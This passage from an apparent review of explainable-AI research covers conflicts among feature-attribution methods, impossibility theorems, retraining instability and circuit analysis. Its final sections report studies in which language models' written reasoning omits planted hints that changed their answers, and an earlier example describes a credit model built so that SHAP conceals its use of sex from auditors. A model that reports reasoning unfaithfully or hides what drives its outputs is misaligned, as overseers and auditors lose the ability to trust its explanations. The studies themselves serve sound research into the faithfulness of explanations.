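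In the pneumonia case, two people give explanations that seem to contradict each other, but both are right. An engineer tells a hospital's review board that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death. A doctor tells the patient that the hospital is admitting her because asthma makes her pneumonia more dangerous. The engineer is talking about the risk with the usual intensive care, and the doctor is talking about the risk without it. The engineer has a duty to report what the network does, based on its outputs, while the doctor has a duty to protect the patient, based on medical knowledge about lungs. If they exchanged explanations, both would fail in their duties, because the board would learn nothing about the network and the patient might go home.

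Differences in evidence can also produce a real contradiction. The credit model that favours men is built so that SHAP attributes its decisions to an innocuous feature. An auditor who has only the SHAP charts reports that the model does not use sex, but the developer knows that it does. If the auditor followed every rule of her profession, her report was justified but false. Her profession can decide whether she did her job properly, but not whether the model uses sex.

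### Whether anything goes

Critics may object that if practices set the standards, then any explanation is acceptable wherever enough people accept it. Ehsan and Riedl reject this, saying that pluralism doesn't mean that anything goes. In a later version of their paper, *Social construction of XAI* (2024), they add that closure answers the charge of relativism, because some interpretations eventually become the norm. This answer is weak because closure would explain why people stop disagreeing, but they could agree on something false or harmful. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about ethics, arguing that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it.

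A better answer starts from the purpose of an explanation. According to *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whether an explanation method is suitable depends on the topic, the person who needs the explanation, that person's goal and the method itself. Researchers disagree about methods because they have different goals. Once someone has specified a goal, whether a method serves it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Several explanations of one decision can therefore be justified, because several people have legitimate goals, but many other explanations remain unjustified.

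An explanation that claims to describe a model fails if it is false about the model. Philosophers disagree about how central truth is to explanation. *3Es for AI*, a review of the debate, contrasts Andrés Páez, who requires both the explanation and the thing it explains to be true, with others who see explanation as a process or a dialogue. But a dialogue with false answers still fails the person who asked the question. Hancox-Li and Kumar, who are wary of claims to objective truth, still allow that some views are "less false" than others, which commits them to there being something the views can be false about.

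A true explanation can also be unacceptable because it conceals something. Every explanation leaves things out, so omission alone can't be the fault. The bank's letter was wrong because it left out a fact that the applicant was entitled to know and that would have changed what she did next. Babic and colleagues treat misleading accounts the same way, and hold that a justification is worse the more it misleads. The function contains the fact about her sex, but only the relationship between lender and applicant makes it wrong to leave that fact out.

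An explanation may be useless for its stated purpose. If a lender promises to tell applicants how to get approved next time, then naming an applicant's age breaks the promise, even if age was the most important feature. The same information could be valuable to a data scientist deciding which features to keep. Theunissen and Browning report an anecdote from a hospital. Doctors pressed a cancer patient to accept another round of chemotherapy because a system had predicted that it would make a recurrence less likely. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system or which cancers it was reliable for. She was weighing the benefit against more months of misery, and she couldn't judge from the prediction alone how much to rely on it.

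### Plausible falsehoods

Even with these limits, judging explanations by whether people accept them may reward falsehoods that sound right. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, warn that explanations can make people trust a system without establishing that it deserves trust. Theunissen and Browning note that a clear explanation of a wrong result can create such trust, while a confusing explanation can make people distrust a right result. Institutions also have an interest in being believed, and Babic and colleagues concede that some may use justifications merely to placate people and suppress criticism.

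Supporters of the sociotechnical view can reply that acceptance in a serious practice involves more than satisfied users. Medicine and law have procedures for finding mistakes, including audits, appeals and second opinions. Medicine, for example, corrected its own mistake with the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. Its makers tested the technology mainly on white people, and doctors came to rely on it. In 2020, medical researchers showed that it often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so some patients were in more danger than their readings indicated.

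However, the researchers found the error by comparing the oximeter's readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. More discussion among doctors who trusted the device would not have revealed it. The reply therefore works only for practices that can check their explanations against something other than their members' opinions. For a claim about what a model does, that means running the model on suitable cases or examining its workings. Institutions can decide who is entitled to such a check and how thorough it must be, but they can't decide its result. Many real practices are weak here because the company whose explanation is in doubt also controls access to the model.

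## Whether disagreement between methods can be removed

People who cannot examine a model's workings often run several explanation methods on it and trust whatever the methods agree on. This is sensible if the methods measure the same thing, because a conflict then means that at least one is wrong, but it is less sensible if they measure different things. Researchers have counted how often methods conflict, and some have tried to remove the disagreement by averaging over many models or by training models differently.

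### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) carried out the founding study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction. Twenty-one (84%) had often run into disagreement between methods. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from LIME and SHAP weren't comparable, so differences between those numbers didn't bother them. They saw a disagreement when two methods picked different top features, ranked the features differently or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

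From these answers Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Sign agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts a shared feature only if both explanations give it the same sign. Suppose one explanation of a refused loan lists income, debt and age as the top three features, in that order, and another lists debt, income and job length. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. If they agree about the effect of debt but disagree about whether the applicant's income helped or hurt her, sign agreement is 1/3. Rank agreement, which requires a feature to have the same position in both lists, is zero.

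The study compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two variants of the last. One variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and the other, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. The study used COMPAS records of 4,937 defendants, the German Credit data, news articles and photographs. Where a method relied on random sampling, Krishna and colleagues generally took samples large enough that further sampling barely changed the results, so estimation error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

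A neural network learned to predict the defendants' COMPAS risk category from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

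Some of the better scores are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. For the defendants, feature agreement was the share of the top five features, out of seven, that two methods had in common. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so this score could not have fallen below 0.6, even for unrelated methods.

Disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a complex model makes it harder for any method to produce the "true explanation", so different methods make different errors. Complexity can't fully explain the disagreement, because plain gradients and Integrated Gradients also disagreed strongly on logistic regression. Suppose a logistic regression model, which anyone can read, gives a weight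 of 0.02 to each year of age and 0.3 to each earlier offence. For a defendant aged 50 with one earlier offence, the two methods rank the features differently, though neither is mistaken. Gradients rank the offence first, because 0.3 is more than 0.02. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero in effect multiplies each weight by the defendant's own value, so it ranks age first, because 50 × 0.02 = 1 is more than 0.3.

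Sarpong and Commey therefore consider a conflict informative only if both methods explain the same output with the same baseline and the same way of altering cases. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities and should be expected to disagree. By this standard, much of the disagreement in the 2022 study reflects different definitions of importance, so making the methods more accurate would not remove it. A method does have a problem, however, if it gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings.

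More recent studies report similar conflicts, although they don't repeat the 2022 design. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and applies it to the German Credit data and to weather data. Two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes gave the same feature different signs or sizes. Likely places for disagreement include regions where the model has seen few cases and regions where features interact.

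### How practitioners choose

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people (24 elsewhere in the paper) from universities and companies. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two methods or answer that it depends. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that involved it, and the method that multiplies gradients by feature values in only 7%.

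The participants' reasons had little to do with the model being explained. About a third of the reasons were about the method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% were that one explanation better fitted the participant's intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant remarked that a method had credited only age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. Someone who always picks the more intuitive chart could miss such a sign.

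Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants dealt with conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered conflicts, seven used their own rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in all, make up the 86% that the study highlights. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but the answers are consistent with the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which convenience was a more common reason for choosing a method than rigorous research.

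### Attributions and the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that picking the methods with the strongest mathematical justification doesn't help with one of the most common uses of an explanation, which is to work out how the model would respond if a feature changed.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

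Now suppose someone sees only the attributions and must say whether the model's score rises or falls as income goes up a little. She follows some rule, which may involve chance. Let p₁ be her probability of being right when the score rises, and p₂ her probability of being right when it falls, each calculated for the model on which her rule does worst. The theorem states that

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better, however clever it is.

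A model with a single feature is enough to see why. Let x be an applicant's income in units of £10,000, let her income be 5, and let the baseline be an income of 0. With one feature, completeness leaves a method no choice, because the attribution has to be f(5) − f(0). Here are three models that all give her a score of 5:

| Model | Score | Attribution to income | Her score if her income rises to 6 |
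|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 5 − 0 = 5 | 6 |
| B | 1.5x up to x = 4, then 10 − x | 5 − 0 = 5 | 4 |
| C | 5 − x/4 up to x = 4, then x | 5 − 5 = 0 | 6 |

Income gets the same attribution in models A and B, but a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C treat everyone with an income above 4 identically, but income gets an attribution of 5 in one and 0 in the other. The proof likewise fixes any behaviour near the applicant, then changes the function further away until the attribution equals any chosen number. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, because the income part can be one term in a larger sum.

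The construction needs a model flexible enough for its slope to change, such as a neural network. It doesn't work for linear models, where anyone who knows the baseline can recover the slope from the attribution. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients when the changes are small enough, because gradients measure the slope at the applicant's position. They would give 1, −1 and 1 for the three models.

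Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of the inference that the theorem undermines. Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility rules of cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Model C shows that a value of zero can't establish this in general, though Liu and colleagues may still have been right about those particular rules.

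The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. One is a calculation for simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. Under mild conditions on the comparison group, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models.

The other reply is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten neural networks, took 20 cases and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction. Running the networks on the altered cases showed whether raising the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. The researchers then tested how well the attributions predicted these answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients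 nearly always did about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

Part of the failure on the first question comes from the experiment's use of a larger positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. Even in a linear model, SHAP gives a negative number to a helpful feature if the person has less of it than average. A more careful reader could correct for this, but the experiment is still a fair test of common practice, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples of similar readings.

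They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it. An applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help can have the lender rerun her application with a higher income, and one run answers the question for each of the three models in the table. Other questions take more runs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a ten-pixel watermark by 5% could move an X-ray model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that wasn't there. By their formula, a single pixel would need only five runs, since the number of combinations to try grows very quickly with the number of features.

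If someone wants to know how a change in her circumstances would affect a model's decision, the model can be run with that change. She then needs neither SHAP nor gradients, so the disagreement between them remains but no longer matters to her. She needs someone to run the model for her, and she has to describe a realistic change, such as a better-paid job that also resets her years of employment.

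### Retraining and correlated features

Explanations from the same method can also change when the model is retrained. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use at each step, and a number called the random seed determines them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) imagine a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. With one seed, SHAP ranks income first and the lender's letter cites insufficient income, but with another, SHAP ranks the ratio first and the letter cites excessive debt.

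Their theorem is about rankings of features by importance for a whole model, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values over many cases. They would like such a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
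- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.)

The only assumption is what they call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, the procedure can produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more importance to the second. The proof that no ranking has all three properties then takes four lines:

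1. By the Rashomon property, some model f gives feature j more importance than feature k, and another model f′ gives k more importance than j.
2. A complete ranking must put one of the two first. Suppose it is j.
3. A stable ranking then puts j first for every model, including f′.
4. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ puts k first, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts k first, the same argument applies to f. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs. They say the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both, but their own proof doesn't rely on that claim.

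The theorem is almost obvious once stated, because one list can't match two models that differ. Its importance depends on how often the Rashomon property holds. The property should hold when two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping their roles in a model that relies on one produces an equally accurate model that relies on the other.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They regard this as a lower bound, because the survey would have missed many milder cases. But changing the seed in their experiments also changed which records they used for training and testing, so the flip rates they report may overstate the effect of retraining alone. They checked this on breast-cancer data with 30 features, where they called a pair of features unstable if the two swapped order in more than 10% of model pairs. In the original set-up,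 37% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when the training and test records stayed fixed.

Two correlated features can have a stable ranking if one is clearly more important. In the breast-cancer data, the mean area and mean concave points of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.82, but one was clearly more important, and their order flipped in only 2% of comparisons. The worst perimeter and worst area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48%.

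The theorem itself needs only the Rashomon property, whereas the paper's numerical results need more. One formula predicts how much a type of model that builds decision trees in sequence will favour one of two equally useful features with correlation ρ:

importance of the favoured feature / importance of the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees use it, and that each tree captures all the information in the feature it uses. For a correlation of 0.9, it gives a ratio of 5.3. Caraker and colleagues counted how often real trees used each feature and found a ratio between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They advise treating such predictions as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their remark that ranking correlated features is a coin flip also holds only if the features are interchangeable.

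The theorem concerns whole-model rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to the explanation of one woman's diabetes prediction or one applicant's refusal. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases must be at least as unstable on average, because averaging over cases removes some of the variation. But this assumes that the gap in importance between two features is no bigger for an individual than it is overall. The gap may be much bigger for a patient with an extreme value of one feature, which would make her explanation more stable.

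Changing the type of model has a similar effect. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets, looking only at cases where two models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Pairs of the same type agreed much better, which is consistent with the flips that Caraker and colleagues found, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight features still leaves a correlation of 0.98. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) similarly reports that saliency maps of chest X-rays were hard to reproduce across different neural network designs.

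Thackshanaramana describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. Thackshanaramana concludes that the practitioner has no principled way to prefer one account. That is true of a practitioner who hasn't chosen a model, but once a court uses one of the models, the explanation has to describe that model. Thackshanaramana notes in one of the proofs that SHAP values depend only on the function and the comparison data. So if two models get different SHAP values with the same comparison data, and sampling error doesn't explain the difference, the models must be different functions, and both explanations can be right.

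Sampling error is a small part of the problem. Caraker and colleagues recalculated SHAP 20 times for one fixed neural network, each time with a new random comparison sample, and 11% of the feature pairs were unstable. When they instead used 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. More computation on one model would therefore not remove most of the variation.

### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose to give up completeness in their sense and allow ties. A data scientist trains, say, 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the data scientist uses a statistical test to check whether the gap is large enough to rank the features. If the gap is less than about two standard errors, the report lists the features as tied.

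On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and in 3.7% after averaging over 25 models. Recalculating SHAP on resampled data for a single model did not change the flip rate. Averaging can help less on real data. For perimeter and area in the breast-cancer data, the flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages over 25. It was zero for averages over 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so every such average presumably used the same ones. By their formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

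Whether a tie is the right answer depends on the question. If a medical researcher asks whether perimeter or area is the better sign of cancer, a ranking that reverses when the model is retrained with a different seed would mislead her. A tie is correct here, because these data and this training method don't separate the two. Caraker and colleagues call this a population-level explanation because it describes the models that a training procedure tends to produce, whereas a model-level explanation describes one of those models.

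A refused applicant usually needs an explanation of the particular model that refused her. Suppose the lender uses lasso, a method for training linear models that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Half of the training runs keep income, and the other half keep the ratio of debt to income. The two features tie when averaged over all runs, and Caraker and colleagues suggest that the letter to the applicant could then name both as joint reasons. But if the model that refused her kept only income, paying off all her debt would not change her score. The averaged explanation would then be false of her decision, even though it is more stable across training runs than the true explanation, which names only income.

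The same distinction weakens Caraker and colleagues' claim about discrimination audits. They argue that if a postcode stands in for race and is correlated with income, an audit that ranks features by SHAP is no more reliable than a coin flip, because another seed could reverse the order. But whether the lender's current model relies on postcodes doesn't depend on what other seeds would produce, and an auditor may only want to know about that model. The result is more worrying if the lender retrains every month, or if it can keep retraining until postcode ranks low. Caraker and colleagues partly allow for this distinction. For purposes such as finding faults in a model already in use, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values together with the average and a warning about instability.

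The warning may be the most useful part for the applicant. She would learn from it that an equally accurate model might have given a different reason, and perhaps a different decision. No faithful explanation of the chosen model contains this fact about the lender's choice of model.

### Training a model until the methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the explanation. They trained the model for accuracy as usual, but added a penalty that grows when plain gradients and Integrated Gradients disagree about the same case. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the penalty's weight relative to accuracy.

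The method worked on all three datasets tested, which covered bank marketing, house prices and electricity. On the housing data, the share of feature pairs that gradients and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% after the new training. Agreement also improved between methods not used in the training, rising from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in the electricity example, but remained more accurate than a linear model.

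The penalty probably improves agreement by making the network simpler. Plain gradients match Integrated Gradients most easily when the network has the same slope all along the path from the baseline to the case, as a linear model does. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest this themselves. The methods are explaining a new network, on which their different definitions of importance matter less, and have not become better at explaining the original one.

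A lender could reasonably prefer a model for which the main explanation methods give an applicant similar reasons, because less then depends on which method the lender uses. Rudin prefers models people can read for much the same reason. However, agreement between the methods is not evidence that the reasons are correct, and Schwarzschild and colleagues say that more consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

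Methods can agree and all mislead in the same way. In the suppressor example, gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all gave importance to a measurement that has no connection with the disease. A doctor who took their agreement as confirmation would be more confident in a false conclusion than if she had used one method. Agreement is also weak evidence when methods share a definition. *XALIGN* treats agreement across methods as the most informative result, but two of its three methods, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, are ways of calculating Shapley values. A match between them suggests that the software has done the calculation properly, but it can't show that Shapley values answer the user's question.

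### What each of the four positions can accept

Someone who thinks that facts about the model make an explanation correct or incorrect can accept all of these results. Bilodeau and colleagues could show that attributions did no better than guessing only because they already had the right answers from running the networks. The variation under retraining is also consistent with this view, since different models have different facts. But the view has to give up the idea that an importance score is itself the fact people are looking for. For example, the score of 5 for models A and B is correct, but it doesn't show whether a raise would help.

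The theorems support the view that there is no unique true explanation less than their titles suggest. Both limit what a list of scores or a ranking can convey, but neither implies that a precise question about a model has several answers. The results on retraining do confirm one part of the argument by Bordt and colleagues, that the data don't determine which of two interchangeable features comes first. But a question about the training procedure may still have one correct answer, that the two features are tied.

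The view that truth depends on the question fits the evidence best. "Which features does this model rely on?" and "Which features do models trained this way rely on?" are different questions, and no single complete ranking can answer both when correlated features swap ranks from one model to another. Even on this view, a given method may be unable to answer a clearly stated question. For example, an applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, but her SHAP values may be useless for answering that.

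A regulator can still decide whether a lender must explain only the model it used or also disclose that an equally accurate model would have given other reasons, and whether a letter that must state the principal reasons may report a tie. But it cannot make a ranking faithful, stable and complete by requiring it to be. Practitioners' habits do not yet provide a standard either. The participants in the 2022 study favoured SHAP by a wide margin, although SHAP did about as well as guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues used it to predict the effect of changing a feature.

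## Whether looking inside the model or asking it settles the matter

The explanation methods in these comparisons relate a model's inputs to its outputs and leave out the steps in between. Information about those steps might supply the missing ground truth, and researchers have tried two ways to get it. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to describe the computation inside a network. With a language model, they can also ask the model why it gave an answer.

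### Circuits and how to test them

A neural network consists of parts, such as single neurons or larger blocks, that pass numbers to one another. The number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. A circuit is a subset of the parts and connections that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. To test a claimed circuit, researchers run the network on one input, overwrite some activations, often with values copied from a run on a different input, and see how the output changes. The circuit is necessary if overwriting it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they overwrite everything else.

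Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. With 18 selected neurons removed, it answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons instead left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The demonstration shows that the selected neurons affect the answer, but not that all 18 are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect.

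### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

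(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

To find out how the network computed XOR, they first removed parts of it in every possible combination. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit together, and found an average of 536 per circuit and more than 45,000 in all.

A simple case suggests why there are so many interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these interpretations, but often it doesn't.

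Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

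This result is harder to explain away than the conflict between SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which measure different things. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour, the type of explanation and the test, and still found many explanations. However, the claim that a circuit can compute XOR by itself can be true of all 85 circuits, just as 100 counterfactuals can all be true of one borrower. The circuits conflict only if each is claimed to be the mechanism the intact network uses, and deleting the rest of the network doesn't test that.

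The two algorithms are a more serious problem because they describe different intermediate steps, yet both pass the test. Either the test is too weak or there is no fact about which algorithm the network implements. Méloux and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They suggest stricter criteria, but also note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

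### Whether different circuits do the same thing

The main reply from 2026 is that circuits that look different can compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models on a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others.

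The circuits had different connections, even when Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction with the same kind of words. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished these two mechanisms.

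In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that the differences are superficial. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale ran thousands of combinations of settings from published software and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement located the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the second most common in its late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost unrelated.

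Some of this instability came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still differed, versus 38% for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same conclusion.

These two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the method, including what replaces a removed signal and how the result is scored. Analysts who define importance differently will often find different circuits, just as they get different feature attributions.

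Yavuz shows how much the replacement value matters. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations hardly vary between questions. Circuits therefore need a baseline too, since these neurons help explain the answer "Paris" when the comparison is the network with them set to zero, but not when it is the same network answering about another capital.

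Yavuz also ran the *Lion King* test and other two-step questions on three smaller models, trying all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. In one model, overwriting four neurons was enough to turn "Scar" into "Simba". Overwriting all 12 changed the answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. These cases are like that of the applicant whose low income and high debt were each enough for a refusal.

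Looking inside models can also reveal differences that don't show in their behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 networks that all tracked perfectly whether a string of digits had so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest set of units that carried this information, according to a fixed test, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

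### Models built with a known algorithm

Researchers can also start from the algorithm and build the network around it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two tools for this. Tracr turns a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. InterpBench provides networks with the same circuits but with weights that look more like those from ordinary training. Both tools provide a known answer for checking explanations of circuits, as planted answers do for feature attributions. The paper's benchmark has 84 circuits, with labels for the roles of 163 components.

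In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench networks to examine the standard score for circuits. This score measures how well a circuit preserves the model's output when other values replace the signals from outside the circuit. They compared each known circuit with altered circuits of the same size, and separately checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new inputs.

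On one task, with zeros as the replacement values, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons, and that circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With replacement values from other inputs, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in only 1.1% of comparisons, and the errors made little difference. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered signals, which make the remaining parts work under unfamiliar conditions. But their separate check also used values from other inputs, so it may favour that version of the score.

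These networks do have a ground truth, and checking against it showed that one score often rated the wrong circuit higher than the right one. But this ground truth describes the network in terms of the program's steps, and a description of every neuron's arithmetic would also be true, though far less useful to most people. As with planted answers, results on such networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

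### False features that pass a causal test

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, some researchers match the algorithm's variables to patterns of activation. They count the match as good if changing a pattern has the same effect as changing the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, this test can match any algorithm to any network if the patterns may be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, even networks with random weights got nearly perfect scores.

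Restricting the patterns to simple ones doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Suppose this neuron's value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. Another signal controls the verb, and its value is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are".

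An analyst mistakenly treats an equal mixture of the two numbers as one feature, and copies it from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. This raises both numbers by 3, so the verb signal goes from −1 to 2 and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

Sutter and colleagues found such features in experiments on grammar and on two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the test is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. They can call the gender explanation false only because it gets a fact about the model wrong, which supports the view that such facts determine whether an explanation is correct. These facts are harder to establish in real networks, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that even defining when two signals operate independently is difficult.

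### Asking the model about a planted hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this text as an explanation. To check it, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

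*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether models' reasoning acknowledges hints, using 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

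Users may see even less than this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. They found that in many cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer.

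The models also answered the same question many times. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once. Repeated attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is sound, but it does little to help a user who gets one explanation that omits the reason the answer changed.

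### Asking about trained preferences

A second design plants a preference instead of a hint. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary people. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats according to random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used each model's later choices to estimate its weights, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each feature.

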